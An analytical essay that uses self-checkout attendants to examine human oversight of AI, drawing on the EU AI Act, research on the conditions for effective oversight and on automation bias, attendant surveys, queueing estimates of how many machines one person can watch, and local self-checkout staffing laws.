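# Self-checkout attendants as a test of human oversight of AI

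## What an attendant does and what human oversight of AI requires

A self-checkout is a fixed machine where shoppers scan, bag and pay for goods themselves, and shops commonly put one employee, the attendant, in charge of several. Suppose an attendant is overseeing six machines. One shopper has scanned a bottle of wine and cannot continue until the attendant checks their age. Another shopper's sale has stopped because they moved a bag and the weight no longer matches the scanned goods. A third is weighing grapes but has pressed the button for onions. A fourth taps his card, does not notice that the payment failed, and walks out. The attendant goes to the wine first and sees neither the grapes nor the failed payment.

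The scene is imaginary, but its details are common in real shops. For *Self-Checkout Loss* (2020), Gamman, Thorpe and colleagues had designers shadow attendants at four retailers. "If you help one person, you can't see them all," a member of staff told the researchers. Six machines is also about as many as attendants think one person can handle. In a large trade survey, 84% of respondents wanted no more than that, according to Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *ECR Retail Loss report offers insights into realities of managing self-checkout* (2022). The job matters to many shops. Self-checkouts handled 54% of transactions at the retailers that shared data for a 2026 study, Convenience Store reported.

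Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence rely on an arrangement much like self-checkout. A system makes or recommends decisions, and a person watches it, notices errors and steps in. This is usually called human oversight. Shops have years of experience with one person watching many machines, which may help show whether attendants can do what human oversight of AI requires, and whether the limits of attention that affect them also make people who review AI less effective. The answers depend a good deal on how the two jobs differ.

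### How a self-checkout sale runs and goes wrong

The shopper scans each item's barcode and puts the item in a bagging area. Loose fruit has no barcode, so the shopper picks it from a touchscreen list and a scale weighs it. The shopper then pays by card or cash and leaves. In *Self Checkout*, ECR Retail Loss, a research group that retailers and manufacturers run together, calls this process "a radical leap of faith" in the shopper's accuracy and honesty.

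The usual safeguard at self-checkout is a weight check, which compares the weight in the bagging area with the weight of the goods on the bill and raises an alert when they differ. Beck's *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022) surveyed 93 retailers and found that they used weight checks more than any other control on fixed machines and thought them the most effective. Some steps need an employee regardless of the weight check. Oracle's *Associate Functions*, a manual for one checkout program, lists what staff can do during a sale: verify an age, change a price, cancel an item, or suspend or cancel the whole sale.

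A missed scan is an item that leaves the checkout without appearing on the bill. This happens when the barcode faces the wrong way, one item hides another, or something stays in the trolley. ECR Retail Loss put such goods at 0.44% of self-checkout sales, in data covering €72 billion of transactions. The attendant has to notice the item, walk over and get it scanned, which can be unpleasant. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2024) draws on interviews with 22 current and former American cashiers. One had just asked two women whether they wanted to pay for all the meat they had left under the bags in their cart, and they responded with verbal abuse.

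It is unclear how much of this is theft. Beck's retailers attributed 48% of their self-checkout losses to malice, while Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss, quoted in The Grocer on the 2026 study, attributed most of the loss to ordinary people's everyday mistakes. An attendant usually cannot tell theft from a mistake, because a packet at the bottom of a trolley looks the same in both cases.

Choosing the wrong product from the menu is harder to spot. If a shopper enters grapes as onions, a weight check doesn't catch the error because the recorded weight is correct. Someone has to compare the food with the words on the screen, and staff told Gamman and colleagues that those words are hard to read from a distance. One shopper admitted pressing the cheapest option without knowing which kind of loose apple was in the bag. An attendant who catches the error can cancel the item and look up the right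 one.

Leaving without paying, which the trade calls a walkaway, often looks exactly like paying. Some machines print a slip for a declined card that a casual observer could mistake for a receipt. Eighteen retailers answered a questionnaire for ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout "Walkaway" Problem*, and the few that measured walkaways mostly put them between 0.3% and 0.7% of self-checkout sales. Several had no reliable figures. Some retailers train attendants to ask "Would you like a receipt?" to politely get the shopper to look at the screen again. Attendants can do little once the shopper has left, although one manager interviewed by Moradi and colleagues would run after people and tell them that their card had not gone through.

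So the attendant has wide powers over the machine but limited power over the shopper. Stores tended to advise the cashiers interviewed to report a suspected theft rather than intervene, partly because the shopper might be armed. Twenty-two interviews are too few to show how common such advice is, and the researchers found some of their first interviewees through an online forum for disgruntled retail workers. A second group, recruited through Facebook advertisements, told them much the same.

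### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act sets out in detail what a person overseeing an AI system should be able to do, if the Act classes that system as high-risk. High-risk systems are either stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, or parts of products that EU safety law already regulates. An ordinary supermarket till is in neither group, so these provisions do not cover it.

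The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, has to deliver it in a form that enables overseers to do several things, as far as the circumstances call for them:

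- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide in any particular case to disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone from biometric data, two people must also separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

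The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must find people to oversee it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, these overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer asymmetric, because the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, though the overseers work for the deployer. Awareness is also a modest demand, since a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

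None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and 2 August 2027 for products (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

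### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 requires effective oversight but leaves open when oversight is effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to fill that gap by asking what a person would need to reduce risk reliably. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has power to change the outcome ("causal power"), access to the relevant facts ("epistemic access"), control over their own attention and conduct ("self-control") and intentions that fit the role ("fitting intentions"). A self-checkout attendant can fall short on any of these four conditions.

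Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have the power to change the outcome, which excludes people who only watch and people whose options exist only in appearance, such as a stop button that does not work. An attendant who can cancel an item has real power over a wrong price, but very little over a shopper walking off with an unpaid bag if the store's instruction is to report it and stay put.

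An overseer needs to know that something is going wrong and how to fix it, but doesn't need perfect knowledge. At a self-checkout, the relevant facts are what is in the bag, what is on the screen and whether the payment went through. Gamman and colleagues found problems with all three. Crowds create blind spots, the on-screen text is small, and neither shoppers nor attendants can easily see that a contactless payment has gone through.

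Self-control, in the technical sense used here, requires the overseer to be able to decide on any available course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping their mind on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of driverless cars, where so little happens that a normal person's mind would wander. Quiet hours at a self-checkout are similar. The cashiers whom Moradi and colleagues interviewed passed the time by tidying displays or, when no manager was around, playing games on a phone. In busy hours, other people can direct the attendant's attention. A cashier at a large grocery chain described thieves whose partners set off an alert at another machine so that the attendant has to go there.

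Oversight also depends on what the overseer wants. Attendants may well want people to pay, but they also want to avoid a shouting match, and their managers want the queue to move. One attendant described the watching as "stalky". Another, who had since moved to the deli counter, disliked being the type of person who expects theft. Sterz and colleagues treat conflicting roles as a threat to fitting intentions. Their example is a personnel manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard against unfair selection. They find little in the AI Act that corresponds to the condition of fitting intentions, since the law mostly concerns what people do rather than what they intend. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on their definition and suggests that more satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely. That seems plausible for attendants too, though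 more satisfying work would not make them less afraid of angry shoppers.

The conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues count this vagueness as an advantage, but it means that two people could apply the definition to the same shop and disagree. The definition still has a clear consequence for blame, because on their account a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. A shop that gives one attendant more machines than anyone could watch would then have a weak case for blaming that attendant for a missed scan.

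*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead defines effectiveness by results, so oversight works to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. That is the better test where good figures exist. The four conditions are more useful for finding out why an arrangement fails, and a shop or a regulator can apply them before anything has gone wrong. The paper also separates handover, in which a person takes over because the system has reached its limits, from error detection, in which the person must find a fault in what the system has done. An age check at the till is a handover. The grapes require error detection, and the machine does not alert the attendant to check them.

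### Three ways of not noticing

Psychologists have several names for failures of attention, and people who write about AI often run them together.

Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals as they spend longer on watch. It occurs even without automation, and experimenters have studied it since the 1940s in people who only watch a display. For example, an attendant who was alert at the start of a shift might miss a hidden packet after two uneventful hours.

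Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works, typically while busy with something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the standard account, in which people give less attention to the channels that a machine handles. For example, an attendant sorting out a coupon may never glance at the other machines because the weight sensors nearly always catch problems. Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other tasks is rational when a system is reliable, but that a long run without bad consequences can then lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness.

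Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. An attendant shows it by waving a shopper through because the screen shows a completed sale and no alert, even though the attendant can see an unscanned joint of beef in the trolley. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term both to acting on a system's wrong advice and to overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. It also describes the opposite failing, disuse, in which people stop relying on an aid, often because it has given too many false alarms.

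Complacency and automation bias can be hard to tell apart. An error of omission can come from complacency, if the person failed to look, or from bias, if the person looked and deferred to the system. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) defines automation bias as blind reliance without active monitoring, which others would call complacency. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies may differ. A rest break might help a tired watcher but would probably do little for one who has learned that the sensor is nearly always right.

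### Hits, misses and false alarms

To measure how well a person or camera monitors something, we have to count mistakes as well as successes. In an invented example, a camera system monitors 1,000 self-checkout sales, 20 of which contain a missed scan.

| | Missed scan | No missed scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 (hits) | 49 (false alarms) | 64 |
| No alert | 5 (misses) | 931 | 936 |
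| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A hit is a real event that the system detects, a miss is a real event that it overlooks, and a false alarm is an alert without a real event. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain a real event, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Although this system catches three quarters of the missed scans and wrongly flags only 5% of the clean sales, the attendant who answers its 64 alerts will find a missed scan in only 15 of them. That share, 23%, is the alert precision.

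Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same system, with the same error rates, monitors 10,000 sales with 20 missed scans among them, it still catches 15, but it also raises 499 false alarms, so only about one alert in 34 is real. An attendant who has walked over for nothing thirty times has some reason to walk more slowly the next time. An AI system that seldom errs creates a similar difficulty for anyone who has to check its output, since nearly every case they review will be fine.

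### Watching shoppers and watching a machine

Much of what an attendant watches is human behaviour. Moradi and colleagues call self-checkout "pseudo-automation" because the shop has handed the cashier's work to an unpaid customer, and the machine does rather little of it. The shopper decides what to scan, which product to select and whether to pay, and staff supervise the shopper.

A person overseeing AI watches decisions that come from the machine itself. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital in which software analyses head scans, marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist uses the software to reach a diagnosis, and a senior radiologist audits the results. They place the software and its user in the task layer and the auditor in the oversight layer. A self-checkout fits the same scheme, with the shopper as the user and the attendant as the overseer, but the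 shopper makes most of the judgements and therefore most of the errors.

Shoppers know that an attendant is there, which can change how they behave. One former attendant thought that people skip items more readily when a single employee has six or seven customers to watch, which suggests that an attendant can prevent some missed scans just by being visible. Software that reads medical images does not become more accurate when a senior radiologist is present. Shoppers can also take offence or deliberately hide things, which causes much of the strain that attendants describe.

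Attendants do judge a machine's decision, though, when a weight sensor or a camera raises an alert. They have to work out whether the alert is right, and can overrule it. This part of the job is the closest that shop work comes to reviewing an AI system's output, so findings about alerts should carry over to AI more readily than findings about theft. The comparison is still imperfect, because the attendant also has to deal with the shopper. Attendants told Moradi and colleagues that they calm shoppers by blaming the computer, which they can do whether or not the alert was correct.

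## A survey of 6,170 self-checkout attendants

In 2022, 6,170 attendants answered an online questionnaire about their work. Adrian Beck, an emeritus professor at the University of Leicester who studies retail losses, ran the survey and reported it in ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022). The respondents worked for nine large retailers, mostly grocers: four in the United Kingdom, two in the United States, two in Australia and one in mainland Europe. In the survey, 84% of attendants wanted to supervise no more than six machines each.

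Beck reached the attendants through their employers. He approached companies from an ECR Retail Loss working group and advertised on LinkedIn, and the retailers that agreed publicised the questionnaire to their staff. This kept out people who had never worked at a self-checkout, but it also let the retailers control who could take part, and an understaffed company might have preferred to stay out. One retailer supplied 3,072 responses, about half the total, while another supplied 90, so the overall percentages depend heavily on one company's stores. The answers are self-reported, and nobody counted the alerts or timed the attendants. Everseen, which sells camera systems for checkouts, paid for part of the research, and evidence that attendants are overstretched helps to sell cameras. The survey's percentages describe what these attendants think and may not hold for attendants in general.

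### Machines, interruptions and time on the job

Most respondents (59%) usually worked alone. Another 17% usually worked with colleagues, and for the remaining 24% it depended on how busy the shop was. Among those who usually worked alone, 28% watched one to four machines, 34% watched five or six, 22% watched seven or eight, and 16% watched nine or more. So 38% of the lone attendants watched at least seven machines, which is about 22% of all respondents. The Grocer reported the 38% as if it applied to all attendants.

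Beck also asked attendants whether they could effectively monitor their machines. A quarter said no and another 38% said only when it was not busy, so 63% could not cope at busy times. Attendants with more machines had more difficulty. Of those with nine or more, 26% said they could cope, compared with 47% of those with one to four, so over half of the group with the fewest machines were struggling too.

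One reason may be that the number of machines is a poor measure of an attendant's work. Four machines in a station shop at six in the evening could easily be harder to watch than eight in a quiet suburban store. ECR Retail Loss recommends that retailers also consider how old the machines are, how many sales they handle, which checks they carry out and how sharply trade peaks. Even if a company rule or a law fixes the number of machines per attendant, the workload can therefore still vary a lot.

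Attendants are interrupted often. Age checks came up many times an hour for 62% of respondents, security tags that staff had to remove for 59%, and weight alerts for 56%. More than half dealt at least hourly with barcodes that would not scan, loose items that shoppers could not find on the menu, and problems with contactless payments. About a third believed that shoppers deliberately skipped items at least once an hour, and similar shares believed the same about leaving without paying and about choosing the wrong product. The attendants had to guess at shoppers' motives, so the figures for deliberate misuse are less reliable than those for age checks.

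Of the respondents, 46% usually supervised the self-checkouts for two to three hours before a break or another task, 21% for one to two hours, 26% for three to five, and 7% for more than five. Most (67%) had supervised self-checkouts for over a year.

Of the attendants surveyed, 74% had received some training, but for 35% of those it had lasted only about an hour. Among people with training, 42% felt able to monitor all their customers, compared with 24% of people who had none or were unsure. Longer training also seemed to help: the share was 35% among those with about an hour's training and 53% among those with a day or more. Beck concludes that training makes a difference. That may well be true, but retailers that pay for a full day of training may also put more people on the shop floor, and the survey data can't separate the two effects.

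### How many machines one person can supervise

Engineers who study people in charge of several robots have a formula for how many one person can handle. They call this number the fan-out, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the idea to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, apply it to drones. In plain words, it is:

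machines per person = (time a machine runs unattended ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

While one machine runs by itself, the person can deal with others in turn. The division gives how many others, and the 1 counts the first machine.

Suppose each self-checkout runs for 270 seconds before it needs the attendant, who then takes 30 seconds to fix the problem. The formula gives 270 ÷ 30 + 1, or ten machines. These times are invented, because Beck's survey did not measure any, though it recommends that retailers start recording how often alerts occur and how long shoppers wait. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising inspection drones, estimated a similar interval of about 263 seconds between interventions for each drone.

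Each machine takes 30 seconds of the attendant's time in every 300, or 10%, so an attendant can handle at most ten machines, and with ten does nothing except answer calls. That leaves roughly 70% of the time for watching shoppers with three machines, 40% with six and 10% with nine. A manager who only checks whether alerts get answered might think that all three arrangements work, although the attendant with nine machines has almost stopped watching.

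The calculation also assumes that only one machine needs help at a time. The same formula appears in the mathematics of queues, where one repairer looks after several machines that break down. Sztrik (2004), in *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*, points out that it gives the true maximum only if every machine runs for the same length of time and every repair takes equally long. Shoppers buying wine arrive irregularly, so two or three may need help at once, followed by nobody for several minutes.

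The table below compares regular calls with random ones. The random columns use the same invented averages, 270 seconds between calls and 30 seconds per intervention, but both times are assumed to vary randomly (each following an exponential distribution). The values in these columns come from standard queueing formulas.

| Machines | Time left for watching, regular calls | Time left for watching, random calls | Average wait for help, random calls | Average unbroken spell of answering calls, random calls |
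|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 71% | 7 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 6 | 40% | 44% | 22 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 9 | 10% | 22% | 48 seconds | 104 seconds |

If the calls were perfectly regular, nobody would wait. With random calls and nine machines, a shopper who needs help waits an average of 48 seconds before the attendant turns to them. Once the attendant starts answering calls, an average of 104 seconds pass before they are free to look up, and a shopper needs only a few seconds to slip a packet into a bag. Random calls leave the attendant more free time overall than regular calls would, but only because shoppers are left standing at stopped machines, which cannot make another call while they wait for help.

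Average workload does not show this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots doing laboratory-style tasks would occupy one operator for 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages do not limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits.

The 30 seconds may also increase as an attendant takes on more machines. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide an intervention into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. An attendant with nine machines has more screens to glance at before deciding where to go, and further to walk.

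A harder problem is that people fail to notice when a machine needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones, with software that gave different groups different amounts of help. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that the drone needed attention. The second average includes only waits when the operator was not doing any other task, so operators missed the problem even though they had time to watch.

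Adding such delays to the length of an intervention lowers the ceiling. In the invented shop, one extra minute before the attendant notices a problem or gets to it would reduce the ceiling from ten machines to four, since 270 ÷ (30 + 60) + 1 = 4. In the drone experiment, the delays cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. The smallest cut was in the group with the most automated software, which fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected. Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The invented attendant reaches that level at seven machines if the calls are regular.

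The formula works reasonably well for handovers such as age checks, where the shopper has to wait. It is of little use for error detection, because many missed scans produce no call. The drone operators could still correct a drone several minutes late, but a shopper with an unscanned packet may be in the car park by then. Error detection depends on how much time the attendant has left for watching and whether they use it to watch.

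### What designers saw on the shop floor

Beck's survey doesn't show what attendants do when several things happen at once. Gamman and colleagues came closer to finding out when they visited Asda, Carrefour, Lidl and Tesco. They found that attendants cope with overload by focusing only on the most urgent alerts. This is a sensible way to keep a queue moving, but it means that anything without an alert gets the least attention when the shop is busiest.

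The attendants also did work that alert counts leave out. Shoppers at the front of the queue often waited for an attendant to point them to a free machine, even in quiet periods. Others scanned a whole basket before finding out their machine did not take cash. Some walked up to machines that were out of order, which staff tried to prevent with neon cards and upturned baskets. Unless the 30 seconds in the example also covered this work, the attendant would have even less time to watch.

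More equipment did not always help. Some self-checkouts have coloured lights to show which machine needs attention, but one attendant said the lights made it harder to know what was going on and preferred to watch the shoppers. Another doubted that attendants would use tablets or extra screens, because they already had too much to focus on. Yet in the 2022 survey, large majorities thought that new kinds of alert would be effective. Attendants may want alerts about things they cannot see, such as a failed payment, but not an extra display of things they can see by looking up. They rated the weight check, which they knew from experience, among the least effective technologies, and Beck suspects this is because of false alarms.

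The two studies differ more sharply on staffing. In the survey, 96% thought extra staff would be effective in dealing with losses. When respondents had to choose a single measure, 37% chose more staff and 16% chose better-designed machines. But attendants on several of the designers' visits said they did not need more people, only better positions. One pair who shared a large area wanted to split it so that each could watch half. Another attendant found widely spaced machines harder to monitor because there was more floor to scan, although many survey respondents asked for more space.

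I would expect nearly any overworked group to ask for more colleagues, and Beck makes the same point himself.

Designers tend to look for problems that design can solve. NCR, which makes self-checkouts, also helped pay for their work. The disagreement matters because a second attendant who stands in the wrong place may see little that the first one misses.

### What attendants said in 2011

Eleven years before the large survey, Beck had put similar questions to 955 attendants at six British retailers. In the results, published in ECR Retail Loss' *The Impact and Control of Losses at the Self Checkout* (2011), only 4% thought that shoppers deliberately skipped scanning items every hour, compared with about a third in 2022, and 44% thought that it happened less than once a week. Camera data from one American chain also suggested that shoppers rarely left items unscanned.

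Most attendants did not regard misuse as routine, although 62% had at some point seen a shopper deliberately skip scanning an item and 36% had caught someone stealing. Beck wrote in 2022 that this had changed greatly, and shoppers may have learned what they could get away with. The comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different retailers and countries. More importantly, attendants can only report misuse they notice or suspect, so a low figure could mean that shoppers were honest or that staff were distracted.

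In the 2011 data, 72% of attendants with six or more machines had seen someone deliberately skip an item, compared with 57% of those with four or fewer. ECR Retail Loss says that shoppers may take more chances when they are less closely supervised, or that attendants with more machines may see more sales.

The two surveys agree more closely on workload. In 2011, 54% of attendants with four machines said they could monitor them effectively, compared with 37% of those with six and 18% of those with eight or more. Beck recommended one attendant for every four machines, and 84% of attendants at the time thought four or fewer was best. In 2022, 53% thought so, and 84% thought six or fewer was best. Attendants may have become more skilled or the machines more reliable, but attendants may also have grown used to larger groups of machines. Training did not get longer, though. Two thirds of the trained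 attendants in 2011 had received at least a day, while 60% of those in 2022 had received half a day or less.

### Power, access, self-control and intentions

Attendants' power to change the outcome appears to be the strongest of the four conditions for effective oversight, at least in principle. They can stop or correct a sale, and 80% of those in the 2022 survey felt prepared to deal with shoppers who skip items. But 32% of those who answered the question said violence or verbal abuse occurred at least weekly, and 24% said it occurred about monthly. Respondents blamed long waits for help and confrontations with shoppers they had caught.

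Abuse was more common where attendants had more machines, though the correlation was weak (0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Among attendants who worked stints of more than two hours, 42% reported frequent abuse, compared with 24% of those who worked shorter stints. Longer stints give attendants more time to meet an angry customer, so tiredness need not be the cause. An attendant who expects abuse has a reason to let a doubtful item through without challenging the customer.

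Some of the relevant facts are easier for attendants to get than others. The machine already registers whether a card payment has gone through, so a shop could alert the attendant to non-payment at once, and 90% of attendants thought such an alert would be effective. One complained that the existing message appeared only some minutes after the shopper had left. But the machine may have no record of a packet that stays in the trolley, so the attendant needs a clear view or a camera to spot it.

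Self-control is the condition the job undermines most, at least at busy times. An attendant may know exactly what to look for but still have to spend the next minute and a half on age checks. Sterz and colleagues observe that self-control often has to come before power and knowledge, since a person who cannot direct their own attention has little chance to use either. This may explain why 80% of attendants felt prepared for misuse while 63% could not cope when the shop was busy. Training can teach attendants how to approach a shopper, but it does not give them time to do so while they are helping someone else.

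Beck asked attendants to rank three parts of their job. Helping shoppers came first for 55%, answering alerts for 27%, and preventing misuse for 18%. He sees this as good news, because attendants who help shoppers are also visible and can prevent some misuse as they work. The other 82% may also want to prevent misuse, but the ranking matters when the three parts conflict, as they did for the imaginary attendant who went to the wine first.

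## Laws that set how many staff must watch self-checkouts

Most shops decide for themselves how many machines each attendant watches. But since 21 September 2025, an ordinance in Long Beach, California, has required drug stores and larger grocery stores to have one employee for every three self-checkouts. Two other Californian cities and the state of Rhode Island have since passed laws on self-checkout staffing. Shops' responses give some idea of what happens when close supervision becomes compulsory.

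### Long Beach's ordinance

The ordinance bars the attendant from having other duties that would interfere with watching the machines. According to California Employment Law Report (2025), a blog for employers, the store must also keep a regular lane open with a cashier and limit self-checkout to 15 items. A store running six machines therefore needs two attendants and a cashier.

Some goods are banned from self-checkout. The law firm Seyfarth (2025) lists anything that requires identification, such as alcohol and tobacco, and anything that has a security tag or comes from a locked cabinet. These bans could help attendants as much as the staffing ratio does, because age checks and security tags were among the most common interruptions in Beck's 2022 survey.

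Customers and employees enforce the ordinance by suing. The penalty starts at $100 per employee per day and rises by $100 each day until it reaches $1,000. The City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026), a summary of that nearby city's rules, gives the same scale and applies it to every employee of the store. If Long Beach counts employees the same way, a store with 50 employees could owe up to $50,000 a day.

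The council had first considered a stricter ratio of one employee for every two machines. In April 2025 it asked the city manager, Thomas Modica, for options. In June he told the council in *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (Modica, 2025) that the city had no local data linking theft to self-checkout. Police records do not show which kind of checkout a thief used or how many staff were on duty. Recorded shoplifting rose from 1,705 incidents in 2023 to 2,519 in 2024, then fell about 8% in the first months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. Modica could not tell whether the fall came from fewer thefts, less reporting or new state laws.

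Supporters of the ordinance relied on wider surveys instead, including one of 93 retailers that appears to be Beck's global study. They also argued that self-checkouts account for nearly half of all malicious losses in retail. This looks like a garbled version of Beck's finding that retailers blamed malice for 48% of their losses at self-checkout. Even if that figure is right, most malicious losses could happen elsewhere in the shop.

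Modica suggested that the council could drop the ratio or relax it to three or four machines per employee, but didn't estimate how many machines a person can watch. The council chose three, which is stricter than most attendants in Beck's survey asked for. Modica also estimated that the city would need three to five more employees to enforce the law, at a cost of $500,000 to $1 million, and strongly recommended relying on private lawsuits instead.

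### Why ten of thirteen stores closed their self-checkouts

All four Vons supermarkets in Long Beach and an Albertsons closed their self-checkouts in September 2025, Long Beach Post reported. Vons put up signs attributing the closures to the ban on buying locked-up items at self-checkout. Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association said one store may lock up its razor blades while another leaves them on the shelf, and the machines have to account for the difference. Derek Smith, political director of a union that had sponsored the ordinance, said a store could lawfully close its machines, but he hoped stores that did so would put workers back on the cashier lanes.

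Many of the closures lasted. On 21 August 2026 the city released a follow-up memo based on accounts from 13 store managers and company representatives. Ten of the 13 stores had closed their self-checkouts completely and the rest had restricted them, according to Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*, a Long Beach Post newsletter. The managers complained mainly that the rules were complex. Bottle deposits and individually counted fruit can push a small basket past 15 items, and staff repeatedly had to come over to the machines because of locked goods. The managers also worried about lawsuits and said customers faced longer queues. Some companies had become warier of opening more stores in the city.

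Union representatives said that the ordinance had lightened their members' workload, improved service and made stores safer. Even if they are right, this does not show that attendants supervise better with three machines each. Most of the machines had closed and few attendants were still working under the ratio, so the lighter workload may have come from the closures. The memo contains opinions from people with a stake in the law, but no data on theft or on how many missed scans attendants caught.

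It is also hard to tell how much the ratio contributed to the closures. The stores faced the ratio, the item limit, the product bans and the risk of lawsuits at once, and the signs at Vons mentioned only one of these.

Costa Mesa may be a useful comparison. Its ordinance, in force since 20 April 2026, also bans age-restricted and security-tagged goods from self-checkout and requires a staffed lane. But the city's summary mentions no ratio of attendants to machines. According to the summary, the ordinance asks only for signs suggesting a limit of about 15 items and gives stores 15 days to fix a violation before anyone can sue. If stores there keep their self-checkouts open, the product bans alone probably did not cause the closures in Long Beach. The council plans to review the ordinance in 2027.

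Two employment lawyers, Rosenquist and Stilley (2026), say in *From Long Beach to Providence* that Costa Mesa requires one employee for every three machines. The city's page doesn't mention a ratio. It covers only the key provisions, but a ratio would be an odd thing to leave out. The lawyers report the same ratio for Santa Ana, whose ordinance has an effective date of 18 June 2026.

### Rhode Island's ratio counts cashier lanes

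Rhode Island has passed the first statewide law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state does not limit how many machines an attendant may watch, though the headline of Moran (2026), *Rhode Island becomes first state to mandate staffing ratio for self-checkout*, could easily give the impression that it does.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) requires grocery stores to run one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation, which it calls the "required staffing ratio". A separate clause relieves employees of all other duties, including working a cashier lane, while they monitor self-checkouts.

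A store with nine self-checkouts must therefore open three cashier lanes, but one attendant could lawfully watch all nine machines. The text does not require the store to have an attendant at all. An attendant with no other duties may still have little time to watch, like the one with nine machines in the previous section's invented shop.

The lane ratio makes more sense as a way to protect jobs and give shoppers a choice, which is how its supporters presented it. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), Representative Megan Cotter calls self-checkout "a jobs issue". Senate President Valarie Lawson mentions overtaxed employees, but mainly because shoppers have to wait for them.

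Stores are exempt from the lane ratio before 8 a.m. and after 8 p.m., and during emergencies and severe weather alerts. A store receives a warning for its first violation, then a fine for each day of violation equal to four hours' wages for its highest-paid clerk, up to $500. If that clerk earns $18 an hour, the fine is $72 a day, while a cashier for one more lane from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. costs $216, though the cashier also serves customers. Some stores might find it cheaper to pay the fine if it were the only penalty, but a store that has not complied within 30 days of a notice faces further penalties under the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

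Other proposals also mix the two kinds of ratio. California's SB 1446, a 2024 bill, would have required one employee for every two self-checkouts, but it failed in the Assembly. Its successor, SB 442, would require only one staffed lane whenever self-checkout is open. It passed the Senate by 26 votes to 10 in June 2025, but an Assembly committee postponed a hearing on it that August. LegiScan's *CA SB442* (2025) shows no later action, though Rosenquist and Stilley still listed the bill as pending in 2026. The two-year session ended on 31 August 2026, so the bill has lapsed unless the Assembly passed it in the final weeks.

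Rosenquist and Stilley also listed proposals in Anaheim, Massachusetts, New York City and Ohio as pending, while bills in Connecticut and Washington had died when those legislatures adjourned. Hughes (2026), in *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts*, reported an October 2026 proposal in San Francisco to require one cashier for every three machines.

### What a dedicated attendant costs

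An example with invented figures shows why a shop might resist a ratio of one attendant to three machines. Suppose an attendant costs $18 an hour and only supervises self-checkouts, each of which handles 20 sales an hour. A cashier on the same wage handles 30 sales an hour, so an ordinary sale costs 60 cents in labour. These figures leave out the cost of buying and maintaining the machines.

| Machines per attendant | Attendant cost per machine per hour | Attendant cost per sale | Labour saved per sale compared with a cashier |
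|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6 | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 6 | $3 | 15 cents | 45 cents |
| 9 | $2 | 10 cents | 50 cents |

Moving from nine machines per attendant to three cuts the shop's labour saving on each sale by 40%, from 50 cents to 30. That smaller saving also has to cover the cost of buying and repairing the machines.

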